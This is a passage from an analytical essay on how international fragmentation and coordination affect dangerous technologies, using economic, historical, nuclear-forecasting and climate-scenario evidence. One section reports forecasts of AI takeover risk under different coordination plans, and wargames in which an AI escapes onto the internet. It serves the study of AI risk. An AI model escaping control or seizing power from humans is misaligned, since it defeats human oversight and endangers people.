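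The same paper estimates how fragmentation affects the economy, which is difficult because recessions can cause fragmentation as well as result from it. The main estimate assumes that economic news cannot change the index within the same quarter, since laws and alliances change slowly. On that assumption, an unexpected rise of typical size (one standard deviation) lowers GDP per person by about 0.4% at its worst point, one to two years later. The loss is 0.7% in another estimate, which uses 24 political events that the economy did not obviously cause, such as Iraq's invasion of Kuwait and the fall of the Berlin Wall. Poorer countries suffer more than rich ones. Increases in fragmentation do harm immediately, but the benefits of decreases take two or three years to appear. These estimates follow each shock for only four years, so they are little guide to the effects of invention, which can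 take decades to affect the economy.

The World Economic Forum's *The Global Cooperation Barometer 2026* (2026) is more reassuring. It averages 41 indicators in five areas and finds overall cooperation has barely changed. Cooperation on peace and security has fallen sharply, but cooperation on technology rose by about 3% in 2024. The two indices differ partly because they measure different things. The barometer includes life expectancy, and it counts cheaper lithium-ion batteries and growing trade in computer hardware as signs of cooperation on technology. An AI race that led every country to import more chips would therefore raise its score.

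Neither index includes arms control, inspections or laboratory safety, and some of their indicators can move in the wrong direction. In 2006 the UN Security Council voted unanimously to sanction North Korea after its first nuclear test. This was coordination against a dangerous technology, but Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues count sanctions as fragmentation. Their index also stayed roughly level in the late 1980s, when the superpowers agreed to eliminate a class of nuclear missiles. A general index is more useful for studying the economy, where trade and investment matter directly.

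### One empire and many kingdoms

Between 1405 and 1433 the Chinese admiral Zheng He led fleets as far as East Africa. Then the imperial court ended the voyages, and since it controlled the whole coast, no other Chinese ruler could continue them. Christopher Columbus failed to persuade the king of Portugal to pay for his voyage, so he went to Spain. Writers often use this contrast to explain why Europe overtook China. The economic historian Eric Jones called Europe's division into separate states "the states system". According to a column on VoxEU, a website for economic research, no ruler ever united Europe as the Mongols and the Ming united China, so European rulers had to compete for the best thinkers and craftsmen.

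In *The Market for Ideas and the Origins of Economic Growth*, Mokyr stresses that Europe's political division made it harder for the authorities to suppress innovators. After the Inquisition condemned Galileo in 1633, for example, a publisher in the Dutch city of Leiden printed his next major book. Times Higher Education's review of Mokyr's book *A Culture of Growth* reports that his explanation combines this division with a community of thinkers who moved and corresponded across borders. These exchanges gave Europe something close to a single market for ideas.

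The historian Walter Scheidel argues that Europe could not have grown rich first if it had been united. *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions* (Koyama 2021) reviews his book *Escape from Rome*, which examines how much of history would have to change for a second empire to unite Europe. Scheidel thinks the best chance came in the sixth century, when the emperor Justinian reconquered North Africa and Italy, but plague and invasions soon undid his work. By the time of Louis XIV and Napoleon, any ruler who came close to dominating Europe faced an alliance of the others. Division also left medieval kings too weak to tax at will, so they had to bargain with their nobles, which helped representative institutions develop.

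If inventive societies tend to split up, Europe's division could be a result of its inventiveness rather than a cause. *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2023) makes this less likely by showing that geography could have produced the difference between Europe and China. Its model divides the world into small hexagons with realistic terrain and farmland, then simulates wars between neighbouring states, with chance partly determining when wars break out and who wins. In these simulations, China tends to unite and Europe to remain divided among medium-sized states.

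In an older version of this idea, mountains had broken Europe up. The economic historian Philip Hoffman objected that mountains cover over 37% of modern China but little more than 10% of Europe. The simulations suggest that the mountains' location matters more than their extent. Mountains cut Italy and Spain off from the rest of Europe, whereas most of China's lie to the south and west of its great northern plain. The plain's fertile farmland would also have favoured unification on its own. The two regions unite at a similar pace only when the model removes the effects of both terrain and farmland. But the model does not include invention, so it cannot show that Europe's division caused the Industrial Revolution.

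The timing of Europe's rise is hard to reconcile with the claim that political fragmentation sped up invention. Europe had been divided for well over a thousand years before it clearly pulled ahead in the eighteenth century, and in that time China invented printing, gunpowder and the magnetic compass. India was also divided for long periods and had no industrial revolution. Supporters of the claim can reply that division was necessary but not sufficient, or that the states had to be the right size. It is very hard to test which of these extra conditions mattered, because there was only one original Industrial Revolution. China was also divided for long periods, and the political scientist Victoria Hui rejects the idea that it was bound to be a unified empire.

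The historian Tonio Andrade argues that Chinese gunpowder weapons improved quickly when China faced serious military rivals, as under the Song dynasty (960–1279), and stagnated during a long peace in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. Hoffman likewise describes European history as a tournament, in which constant war eliminated weak states and taught the survivors to fight better. European states also put a far larger share of their people under arms. Koyama estimates that armies made up about 2% of the population in England and France in 1695 and 8.5% in Sweden in 1707, compared with 0.5% in China around 1700. The case that political fragmentation speeds up invention is therefore stronger for weapons than for technology in general.

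Political fragmentation, which protected Galileo's work, would also help the inventor of a dangerous weapon, because if one government closed his laboratory, another might offer him a larger one. Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi left fascist Europe in the 1930s, and in 1942 they helped build the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago, as part of the American bomb project.

### Did Japan give up the gun?

The standard example of a state abandoning a weapon is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed it from 1603 to 1868. Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, while rival warlords fought for control of the country. Japanese smiths soon made them in large numbers. At the battle of Nagashino in 1575, the warlord Oda Nobunaga used perhaps 3,000 gunners to help defeat an army famous for its cavalry. Once the Tokugawa won control, they restricted gunmaking and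 made smiths get permission for their orders.

Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) made the story of Japan abandoning firearms famous. Perrin argued that Japan went back to the sword, partly because the warrior class disliked a weapon that let a farmer kill a trained swordsman. To him, this showed that a society could choose to give up a military technology.

Many historians doubt that Japan gave up guns at all. Regional lords kept them in their arsenals, warriors continued to practise with them, and both sides used them in the Shimabara rebellion of 1637–1638. The historian David Howell has shown that they were also common farm tools, which villagers used to drive boar and deer away from their crops. In 1687 the government was worried enough about guns in the countryside to order a national survey of them. Historians also disagree about how many gunners Nobunaga had at Nagashino and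 whether they fired in rotating volleys, as the traditional account says.

Japanese guns largely stopped improving. Soldiers still carried matchlocks in the early nineteenth century, long after European armies had replaced them. Government restrictions may have contributed, but peace is probably enough to explain most of the stagnation. After the Shimabara Rebellion, Japan fought no major war for more than two centuries, so nobody had much reason to pay for better guns.

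The pause also depended on foreign powers leaving Japan alone. Unification had removed the pressure to improve weapons, but that pressure returned when American warships arrived in 1853, and the shogunate and the regional lords hurried to buy and make modern weapons. Fifteen years later, an alliance of well-armed regions overthrew the shogunate. A world government would have no foreign rivals, which is why Caplan thought a totalitarian one could safely stagnate.

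### When knowledge stops crossing borders

Technological decoupling is the separation of countries' technology industries, which then exchange fewer parts, products and ideas. The International Monetary Fund paper *Sizing Up the Effects of Technological Decoupling* (Cerdeiro, Mano and colleagues, 2021) models several effects of decoupling on the world economy. Its scenarios differ in which technology hubs begin the split and whether other countries must side with the hub they trade with most. Every hub loses in every scenario, and the losses are largest when other countries have to choose a side. A country that already trades mostly with one hub may gain in some scenarios because it faces less competition, but many economies lose around 5% of GDP. Caixin's *IMF's Berger Warns China Tech Decoupling Would Hurt Global Economy* (2021) puts this at about ten times the estimated cost of the trade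 war's tariffs.

In *The Impact of Geopolitical Conflicts on Trade, Growth, and Innovation*, Góes and Bekkers (2022) split the world into an Eastern and a Western bloc based on how similar countries' foreign policies are. In one version, the blocs put tariffs on each other's goods. In the other, trade between them itself becomes more expensive, which is modeled as losing part of every shipment in transit. Firms in the model learn from the goods they buy, so a factory that imports advanced machinery also picks up some of the ideas behind it. Trade barriers therefore raise prices and slow the growth of knowledge.

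A simplified example with invented numbers shows how decoupling can slow learning. A country buys 60% of its supplies at home, from firms with a productivity of 50, and 40% abroad, from firms with a productivity of 100. The average productivity of its suppliers is 70. If decoupling cuts the foreign share to 10%, the average falls to 55. If the country learns in proportion to this average, it now learns about a fifth more slowly. If its productivity growth falls from 2% to 1.6% a year, after twenty years it will be about 8% poorer than it would otherwise have been, on top of the immediate loss from more expensive imports.

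In Góes and Bekkers' results, the worst-affected regions, which are mostly poor, lose more than a tenth of their income. When the model leaves out the spread of ideas, the losses are much smaller and differ less between regions. The largest figures therefore depend on how much firms learn from what they import, which is harder to measure than trade. In April 2025 Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the head of the World Trade Organization, gave a newer estimate that dividing the world economy into two blocs could eventually reduce global GDP by nearly 7%.

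Trade in advanced technology has not yet split that far. Airaudo and colleagues find that trade between politically distant countries has suffered since 2022, but less in high-technology goods than in simpler ones. They suggest that companies cannot easily rebuild the concentrated production networks behind advanced products. The estimated effect is larger when they measure political distance by recent UN votes and smaller when they use economic votes alone. But governments have aimed many of their new trade restrictions and subsidies at advanced technology and critical minerals.

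Knowledge also spreads when people move between countries. The World Economic Forum reports that the United States issued 11% fewer student visas in the first quarter of 2025 than a year earlier. It also reports less cooperation on research across borders, although it had no 2024 figure for cross-border research spending and assumed that spending had not changed.

A leading country may choose to decouple even if the world as a whole loses. Garcia-Macia and Goyal (2021) argue in *International Cooperation in an Age of Technological Competition* that such a country can gain by banning exports of its technology, because the ban keeps a challenger from learning enough to take over the world market. If the technology is dangerous, slower copying could also leave fewer states with it and would let the leader pause for longer, as in Gan's model. But a ban also gives the challenger a reason to build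 its own industry, which would make later bans less effective.

If an economy normally grows by 2% a year, losing 5% of GDP sets it back by about two and a half years, and losing 7% sets it back by less than four. That delay would probably have less effect on when a dangerous technology arrives than a government's decision to hurry.

### Which inventions come first

German chemists discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938. The United States tested a bomb six and a half years later, after spending about $2 billion. A reactor first supplied electricity to a power grid in 1954, in the Soviet Union. Without the war, the power station might well have come first, because companies would have had little reason to build the enormous plants that produced material for the bomb.

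Rivalry can therefore speed up some technologies while the barriers it creates slow down the rest. Suppose that in a cooperative world a very fast method of making vaccines would take 18 years to develop, and an engineered pathogen that these vaccines could stop would take 20. In a hostile world, governments double their spending on the pathogen and cut spending on the vaccine method by 10%. Knowledge also spreads more slowly, which makes all research 5% less productive. If the speed of research rises with the square root of spending, as in Gan's model, the pathogen would take about 15 years and the vaccine method about 20. The method would then arrive five years after the pathogen instead of two years before it.

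These numbers are made up, and other numbers would give the opposite result. Governments that feared a biological attack might also spend more on vaccines. During the Second World War, the American government paid for much of the work needed to mass-produce penicillin because it expected large numbers of wounded soldiers. Rivalry is most likely to make the weapon arrive earlier when governments expect an advantage from striking first, or when the defence would mainly protect civilians and earn little money.

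There is good evidence that rivalry changes which research governments fund. Within a year of the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957, the United States had created both NASA and a military agency for advanced research. Military research can also lead companies to do more research of their own. The economists Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen used changes in defence spending to estimate that when a government spent 10% more on research in an industry, companies in that industry spent roughly 5% more of their own money on research, and productivity rose. Defence research may still draw scientists away from other fields.

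Recent spending looks consistent with a shift towards strategic technologies, but it is not strong evidence that fragmentation is changing the order of inventions. The World Economic Forum reports that all 32 NATO members met their target of spending 2% of GDP on defence in 2025, after more than ten missed it in 2024. Defence budgets, however, pay for salaries, fuel and existing weapons as well as research. Announced foreign investment in data centres rose from about $190 billion in 2024 to an estimated $370 billion in 2025, but companies build data centres mainly because they expect to make money, and they would probably be building many of them even if relations between states were better.

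The evidence is stronger for each half of the argument than for the whole. Rivals spend more on weapons, and barriers between countries probably slow the spread of civilian knowledge. But neither Cerdeiro and colleagues nor Góes and Bekkers model military research, so their results can't show whether a divided world would get a particular weapon sooner. A more direct test would compare inventions in military and civilian fields before and after pairs of countries became rivals. Patents would be the obvious data, but governments often keep weapons patents secret, so the records would be least complete for the inventions that matter most.

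## Expert forecasts under more or less coordination

Treaties, votes and patents are evidence about the past. To estimate how much safer a more coordinated future would be, researchers can also ask for numerical forecasts from people who study a technology or have a good record of prediction. Many of these are conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an outcome assuming that some other event, such as a treaty, happens.

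### Six policies against nuclear war

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest survey of this kind on nuclear weapons. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 110 experts and 41 superforecasters. Each expert had worked on nuclear policy for at least five years, or for two years with a relevant graduate degree. The median participant spent nine hours on two surveys.

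The main question was how likely nuclear weapons are to kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster said 1%. The median was 10% among 401 members of the public who answered a shorter version.

In the second survey, respondents estimated how much each of six policies would lower that risk, and how likely governments were to adopt it if they had to decide within about three years. The table gives the median answers.

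| | Cut in risk, experts | Cut in risk, superforecasters | Chance of adoption, experts | Chance of adoption, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis communications network linking all nuclear-armed states | 25% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| Joint assessment of AI in nuclear command systems, and a halt to high-risk uses | 20% | 7% | 20% | 9% |
| Each nuclear-armed state reviews its own systems for possible accidents and false alarms | 20% | 10% | 15% | 7% |
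| All nuclear-armed states ratify the ban on nuclear tests | 10% | 5% | 6.5% | 5% |
| US president loses the sole authority to launch | 10% | 3% | 10% | 4% |
| Seven nuclear-armed states sign a treaty to stop making material for bombs | 9% | 3% | 5% | 5% |
| All six together | 50% | 42% | not asked | not asked |

The crisis network would be a secure line on which leaders could talk in pairs or in groups. Like the hotline of 1963, it would not remove any weapons, but the median expert expected it to do more than twice as much good as a complete test ban. How much states must do under an agreement may therefore be a poor predictor of how much the agreement reduces danger. Many participants mentioned the Cuban missile crisis, when slow messages between Washington and Moscow added to the danger. Sceptics replied that some governments do not use the hotlines they already have. In February 2023,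 for example, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

Only four of the six policies need an agreement among states. Each government can review its own systems without one, and the rule about the US president is a domestic matter. The 50% for the whole package is therefore not an estimate of what coordination alone would achieve.

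The forecasts for the whole package also don't match those for the six policies taken separately. If the six effects multiplied, the experts' medians would imply a cut of about 65% and the superforecasters' about 36%. The experts forecast a smaller cut, presumably because some of the policies prevent the same wars. The superforecasters forecast a larger one, perhaps because they thought the policies would reinforce one another or that a world able to agree on all six would be safer anyway. Medians from different people need not multiply neatly, so the mismatch is only weak evidence for these explanations.

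Most participants doubted that these policies would be adopted. A network that cuts the risk by 25% but has only a 15% chance of being built lowers the expected risk by less than 4%. The median expert thought the chance of the network being built would rise from 15% to 25% if a charity had $500 million to spend on promoting it.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their list of policies leaned towards restraint, so some experts, who think stronger arsenals prevent war, had few policies for strengthening arsenals to assess. The sample included very few people from eastern Europe or East Asia, where several of the possible wars would begin. Experts with longer careers tended to expect less from the policies.

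### When a treaty is also news

News of a treaty can lower an estimate of risk even if the treaty makes nobody safer, because its adoption reveals something about the world. Williams and colleagues therefore asked participants to ignore such evidence and count only the effects a policy would cause.

Most conditional forecasts don't include that instruction, and they can be badly misleading even when every forecaster is right. For example, the world might be either dangerous or mild, with equal probability, and nobody knows which. A treaty would halve the risk of catastrophe, from 40% to 20% in a dangerous world and from 10% to 5% in a mild one. But governments sign treaties when they are frightened, so they sign in half of the dangerous worlds and only a tenth of the mild ones.

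Of 400 such worlds, 200 are dangerous and 200 are mild. Governments sign a treaty in 100 of the dangerous worlds and 20 of the mild ones. Catastrophe follows in 20 of those dangerous worlds and 1 of those mild ones, or 21 out of 120 (17.5%). The other 280 worlds have no treaty. Catastrophe occurs in 40 of the 100 dangerous worlds in this group and 18 of the 180 mild ones, or 58 out of 280 (20.7%).

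A perfect forecaster would therefore report a risk of 17.5% with a treaty and 20.7% without one. This difference of about 3 percentage points understates the treaty's effect, because most of the worlds that sign were in more danger to begin with. The risk would be 25% if no world signed and 12.5% if every world did, a reduction of 12.5 percentage points.

The error can also go the other way. Suppose the treaty has no effect on the risk, and governments sign it mainly where relations are already good, in half of the mild worlds and a tenth of the dangerous ones. The correct forecasts are then 15% with the treaty and 29.3% without it, so the treaty appears to cut the risk roughly in half.

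A forecast conditional on an agreement can make the agreement look better or worse than it is, and we can't tell which without knowing why governments signed. The likely error depends on the technology. Arms-control agreements often follow an improvement in relations, which makes them look better than they are. An emergency halt to AI development might instead follow a frightening accident, which would make it look worse.

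### War between great powers

Toby Ord has estimated how much existential risk would fall if one form of fragmentation, great-power war, were removed. In *The Precipice*, he put the total risk over the next century at about one in six. He attributed a tenth of that, or about 1.7 percentage points, to great-power war. He put the risk from nuclear war by itself at only about one in a thousand, so on his figures most of the existential risk from great-power war would come indirectly.

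This is one person's rough guess, and it leaves out rivalry that never turns into war, which could still drive two states to race to a disastrous technology.

The nuclear survey allows a partial comparison, because participants estimated the chance of various events before 2030 and how each would change their forecast of nuclear catastrophe by 2045. The median expert gave a 5% chance of fighting between Russia and the United States that killed at least 500 people in a year, and would multiply the forecast of catastrophe by 3.1 if it happened. Starting from a 5% risk of catastrophe, the forecast would rise to 15.5% with such a conflict and fall to about 4.4% without one, a relative drop of about 11%.

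This is close to Ord's estimate of a tenth, but the match is largely a coincidence. He was considering every existential risk and every great-power war over a century, while the survey question covered one pair of countries for less than six years. For the survey's questions about events, experts also gave ordinary conditional forecasts, without the instruction to count only causal effects. An expert who learned of a war would infer that both governments were more reckless than they had seemed, and some of the threefold increase reflects that inference.

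Other events had smaller effects or none. The median expert thought a Chinese invasion of Taiwan and an Iranian bomb were each 25% likely by 2030. The invasion would multiply the forecast by 2.3, and the bomb would multiply it by 1.5. Summits between hostile leaders would not change the median forecast, even though participants were free to treat a summit as a sign of better relations. An accidental nuclear explosion would not change it either. About 15% of participants would lower their forecast after an accident because they thought it might frighten governments into making their weapons safer.

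### What an agreement on AI would add

Ryan Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an organisation that works on AI safety. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates the chance that AI systems take control from humans under five levels of effort:

- Plan A has strong international cooperation and about ten years for safety work.
- In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years.
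- In Plan C, the leading company spends its own lead of two to nine months on safety.
- In Plan D, a small team inside a company works on safety with limited computing power and little support.
- Plan E has almost no dedicated effort.

The risk is 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. The 68-point gap reflects more than coordination, because political will and the time available for safety research also fall at every step from Plan A to Plan E. Only Plan A includes international cooperation.

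Greenblatt later helped write *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of a negotiated slowdown, which uses similar labels. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a company blog's summary of the scenario and its supplements, gives Greenblatt's newer estimates as about 20% for Plan C and 45% for Plan D. If we combine these with the older figures, 55 of the 68 points lie between Plan E and Plan C, neither of which involves any agreement with another country. That leaves at most 13 points for all the differences between a careful company and a world that cooperates.

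Even those 13 points combine the effects of extra time and political will. Extra time is partly a result of cooperation, because a country that slows down alone for ten years will probably be overtaken. Any safety gained from the extra time should therefore count as a benefit of the agreement. Political will, however, precedes the agreement. A government worried enough to sign a treaty would probably also spend more on safety research without one, so that spending should not be credited to the treaty. To isolate the agreement's effect, a forecaster would have to compare two equally worried governments, only one of which has a willing partner abroad.

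Eli Lifland, another author of *AI 2040*, estimated the risk of an AI takeover under each of its plans if a government or company attempted it from early 2029. Hamamoto reports his estimates as chances of avoiding a takeover, which the table converts into chances of suffering one. Takeoff length here is the time between AI that can do all coding and AI that could seize control.

| | Length of takeoff | Risk of AI takeover |
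|---|---|---|
| Verified international slowdown | 6 years | 28% |
| Sabotage of China's programme to gain time | 2 to 3 years | 50% |
| American regulation without sabotage | 1.5 years | 55% |
| Leading company slows down by itself | 1.1 years | 60% |
| Race at nearly full speed | 1 year | 75% |

Lifland expects American regulation to lower the risk from racing by 20 percentage points, and a verified agreement to lower it by another 27. Greenblatt thinks that what a leading company can do alone matters more, and that the agreement adds less. Sabotage, by contrast, gains time by increasing hostility. It makes the takeoff up to twice as long as regulation does but lowers the risk of takeover by only 5 percentage points, and it could also start a war.

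In July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the AI Futures Project, discussed a plan for a verified AI slowdown between the United States and China. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the plan's authors give a 5–20% chance that this slowdown, or something like it, will happen. Kokotajlo put the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% if it does. He thinks the most likely failure is that regulators approve a dangerous system by mistake, followed by the agreement collapsing.

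Such a low chance of agreement makes overall forecasts hard to interpret. Suppose a forecaster sees a 60% risk of catastrophe without a deal, a 15% risk with one, and a 10% chance of getting one. Their overall forecast is 55.5%. Another forecaster who sees the same risk without a deal, but thinks a deal would be useless, would say 60%. Their overall forecasts are almost the same even though they disagree about whether a deal would greatly reduce the risk.

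Kokotajlo's team has also played about 100 role-playing games, similar to the AI races described earlier. Around ten began with the American and Chinese leaders interested in a deal, and these went much better on average, though some still ended badly. In about two, governments restricted computing power without learning what anyone was using it for and made little progress on safety, and then a new American administration abandoned the limits. In another, the US president became a dictator and divided the world with his Chinese counterpart.

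This comparison has the same problem as Greenblatt's plans, because the games that started with a deal also started with leaders who took the danger seriously. The other 90 or so games show the opposite bias. In about four of them, governments agreed to shut down AI development because an AI had already escaped onto the internet. Anyone who only counted outcomes would see that agreements and escapes occurred together, and might conclude that the agreements caused the escapes.

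### Questions that isolate the treaty

The simplest remedy is to tell forecasters to count only causal effects, as Williams and colleagues did. Nobody can be sure that forecasters follow this instruction, since it is hard to imagine Russia and the United States signing a treaty while their relations stay exactly the same. A survey could check this by randomly giving half of the participants the ordinary conditional question and the other half the causal one. The gap between the two groups' answers would show how much of the apparent benefit reflected what forecasters inferred about the world from a treaty being signed, rather than the effects of the treaty itself.

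Another method is to ask forecasters about each kind of world separately. In the invented example, they would say 40% without the treaty and 20% with it for dangerous worlds, and 10% and 5% for mild ones. The two kinds are equally likely, so averaging gives the correct figures of 25% without the treaty and 12.5% with it. For AI, the question might specify how hard it is to make advanced systems safe and how worried governments already are.

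A forecasting question about a treaty should fix the conditions that exist before the treaty but not those the treaty would change. If forecasters had to assume the same number of years for safety research with and without a treaty, they would ignore what may be its main benefit, which is more time for that research.

Researchers can also ask forecasters about a close call. An American president needs 67 Senate votes to ratify a treaty if all 100 senators vote. A forecaster could estimate the later risk if the treaty received 67 votes and if it received 66. The two worlds would have almost the same politics, tensions and technology, so most of the difference between the forecasts would come from the treaty. This method works only for agreements that such a small difference could decide. A close call is harder to imagine for a deal that depends on one leader's considered decision.

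A forecasting question needs to define the agreement precisely. "If a slowdown happens" could mean that leaders sign a document, that inspectors begin work or that the limits hold for a decade. The last version rules out the collapse of the agreement, which is one of the main dangers, so forecasters will give a lower risk. A good question would also specify what happens without the agreement, because a treaty looks more valuable compared with an all-out race than with American regulation.

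Even well-worded forecasts of what would happen under a treaty are hard to score, because the treaty may never exist. If it has only a 10% chance of coming about, there is a 90% chance that nobody will learn how good those forecasts were. Researchers can instead ask about earlier and smaller events, such as whether inspectors will gain access to a particular site within two years, but people who forecast those events well may not be as good at forecasting the effects of a treaty.

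Williams and colleagues tried another approach called reciprocal scoring, in which participants predict the other participants' answers. The third of experts who were worst at predicting the median expert's forecast of catastrophe gave a median forecast of 25% themselves. The median was 0.5% in the middle third and 2% in the top third. However, the experts who best predicted their colleagues' views on events before 2030 tended to give higher forecasts of catastrophe, so the two tests give conflicting evidence on whether the highest forecasts came from less reliable people. Experts can also predict their colleagues' views accurately and still be wrong about the risk.

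### How far the forecasters disagree

Experts on nuclear weapons disagree more about the size of the danger than about how much a policy would reduce it. The middle half of their forecasts of catastrophe runs from 1% to 18.5%. For the crisis network, the middle half expect a cut of between 10% and 51% in their initial risk estimate. In percentage points, the benefit ranges from 0.02 to 4.4, a factor of more than 200. Reporting only percentage points would exaggerate the experts' disagreement about the network, because much of the variation comes from their estimates of the risk without it. 89% of them thought the network would help at least a little.

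Forecasts for AI differ widely, even among people who wrote a report together. For a race at nearly full speed, Hamamoto reports takeover risks from 45% (Greenblatt) to 90% (Kokotajlo). If the leading company slows down alone, the estimates range from about 20% to 70%. With a verified slowdown, Kokotajlo's estimate falls from 90% to 15%, a reduction of 75 percentage points, and Greenblatt's falls from 45% to 7%, a reduction of 38 points.

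These differences depend on which estimates are used. Hamamoto reports that the authors' individual estimates of the risk under a verified slowdown range from 19% to 30%, higher than the figure either man gave elsewhere. If Greenblatt's estimate is at least 19%, he would see hardly any advantage over a company acting alone, for which he gave 20%. The estimates probably differ because "Plan A" meant slightly different things on each occasion, such as a well-run agreement in one case and an average attempt in another. The estimated chance that Plan A happens also differs, at 3–15% in Hamamoto's account and 5–20% in the interview, where the figure included anything similar.

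All these AI figures come from a small circle of colleagues who already favoured a slowdown. The AI Futures Project supplied the 75% risk that Gan used as an input, so Gan's results are not independent support for the project's forecasts. Greenblatt came second among 413 entrants in a 2025 contest to predict progress in AI, which is a good reason to take his views seriously. But the contest rewarded predictions about a single year and had no questions about how a treaty would change the chance of losing control.

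People outside this circle reject the estimates for opposite reasons. thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who finds the scenario implausible because he doubts that superintelligence would bring nearly unlimited power. For Lee, a treaty to prevent an AI takeover would remove very little risk because there was little to begin with. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expects superintelligence built with current methods to be fatal, doubts that the slowdown would work as written. He thinks researchers would probably settle on wrong answers about safety and carry on. He sees the best chance of success in the possibility that the slowdown might produce evidence alarming enough to persuade governments to stop altogether.

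## Coordination as a parameter in long-run scenarios

A long-run scenario has to describe the years leading up to an outcome, including how population and wealth change and which policies governments adopt. A forecaster can skip those years and give one probability of the outcome with a treaty and another without one. Climate researchers have the most practice at writing long-run scenarios, because the temperature in 2100 depends on decades of decisions that nobody has made yet.

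### From a story to a set of numbers

Climate researchers use five scenarios for this century, called the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs). In SSP1, "sustainable development", countries cooperate and turn to cleaner technology. In SSP3, "regional rivalry", nationalism revives, and governments worried about security and competitiveness lose interest in problems outside their own region. According to the Taipei Times (2025), Keywan Riahi, who coordinated work on the pathways, thinks the world has largely followed SSP3 in recent years.

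*The roads ahead* (O'Neill, Kriegler and colleagues, 2015) explains that the researchers first chose the outcomes they wanted to cover, which combined different levels of difficulty in cutting emissions and in adapting to a warmer climate. Experts then listed the features of a society that make each task easier or harder, such as its schools, institutions and energy technology, and combined them into stories. SSP3 is the story in which both tasks are hard.

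*The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways* (Riahi, van Vuuren and colleagues, 2017) describes how groups of five to ten experts then turned each story into tables of assumptions, still in words. Demographers used these to project population and education, and three teams of economists projected growth. Six other teams fed the projections into integrated assessment models, which link the economy, energy, farming and the climate. Together they ran 105 scenarios.

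In SSP3, rivalry increases population partly because governments spend less on education, and women with less schooling tend to have more children. The table compares the two scenarios, with incomes given as rough averages per person in 2005 dollars.

| | SSP1, sustainable development | SSP3, regional rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| World population in 2100 | about 7 billion | about 12.6 billion |
| Yearly income in 2100 | about $80,000 | about $20,000 |
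| Progress in clean technology | fast | slow |
| When countries join a common climate policy | from 2020 | rich regions between 2020 and 2040, poor ones between 2030 and 2050 |
| Models that could keep warming to about 2°C | all six | none of the five that ran SSP3 |

In 2018 a group led by Joeri Rogelj tested a stricter target of about 1.5°C. Again, every model could reach it in SSP1 and none could in SSP3. A model fails when it can't cut emissions fast enough with the technologies and policies its builders allowed. The real world might find others, so these results don't prove that a divided world would have to miss the targets.

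The gap between the last two columns also overstates the effect of coordination. O'Neill and colleagues designed SSP3 to make cutting emissions hard, so the models' failure partly confirms that the design worked. The two worlds also differ in many other ways. People in SSP1 eat less meat and care more about the environment, which they might do without any treaty. Countries also cooperate well on trade and development in SSP5, "fossil-fuelled development", yet SSP5 has the highest emissions of the five scenarios when governments adopt no new climate policies.

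Riahi and colleagues keep climate policy separate from the rest of each story, which makes a cleaner comparison possible. A modeller could combine the population, economy and technology of SSP3 with the climate policy of SSP1. Any improvement would then come from the common policy alone, not from removing the slower effects of rivalry on schools and trade.

### Regions that cooperate and regions that don't

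Economists use another method, which changes only how governments decide and keeps everything else in the model the same. In 1996 William Nordhaus and Zili Yang used RICE, a model of the climate and the economy that divides the world into regions. In one run, no region had a climate policy. In another, each region made the emissions cuts that were best for itself, given what the others did. In a third, all regions made the cuts that were best for the world. Regions cut emissions much more when they cooperated than when they acted alone. But high-income countries could end up worse off under cooperation, which would give them a reason to refuse.

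An invented example shows why the runs differ. Six equal regions can each cut emissions. Each unit cut anywhere saves every region $1 billion in damage, and cutting *a* units costs a region *a*²/2 billion dollars. A region that considers only itself stops at one unit, because the next would cost it more than the $1 billion it saves. If it counted the savings of all six regions, it would cut six units. Total net gains are $33 billion when all six regions act alone and $108 billion when they cooperate.

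Coordination can then enter the model as a single number. Let θ be the weight a government gives to damage in another region compared with damage at home. With *n* regions, each cuts

1 + θ(n − 1)

units. At θ = 0 the regions act alone, and at θ = 1 they cooperate fully. At θ = 0.2 each cuts two units and the total gain is $60 billion, so the first fifth of the way to full cooperation brings more than a third of the extra benefit. The weight can also be negative. At θ = −0.2, governments dislike their rivals enough to make no cuts at all.

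### When the harm is sudden

Climate damage builds up gradually, so an incomplete agreement can still achieve most of the possible gain. If five of the six regions cooperate and the sixth acts alone, the total gain is $93 billion, or 86% of the maximum. The sixth region has no reason to join, since it gains $25.5 billion by staying out and would gain only $18 billion as a member.

Suppose instead that each of six regions has a 1% chance a year of releasing a pathogen that kills billions, and that joining an agreement removes this risk completely. With no agreement, a catastrophe within a century is almost certain. If five regions join, the yearly risk falls by five sixths, but the chance of a catastrophe within the century is still 63% because the remaining region's risk accumulates over a hundred years.

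Sudden harm also makes averages misleading. In the climate models, a world that manages emissions badly still exists in 2100, though it is hotter and poorer. With a sudden catastrophe, most runs might end well while a few end in total destruction, so the modeller needs probabilities, which the SSPs don't include. The SSPs also leave out surprises, such as a major war in SSP3, and Riahi and colleagues say that damage from warming does not affect growth or population in their scenarios.

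Scenarios about dangerous technologies can readily borrow two practices from climate scenarios, running one story through several models and separating policy from background conditions. Governments' ability to learn as they go carries over less well, because they can tighten climate policy when they see temperatures rising faster than expected but may get no such warning before a dangerous technology fails.

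### Four paths for advanced AI

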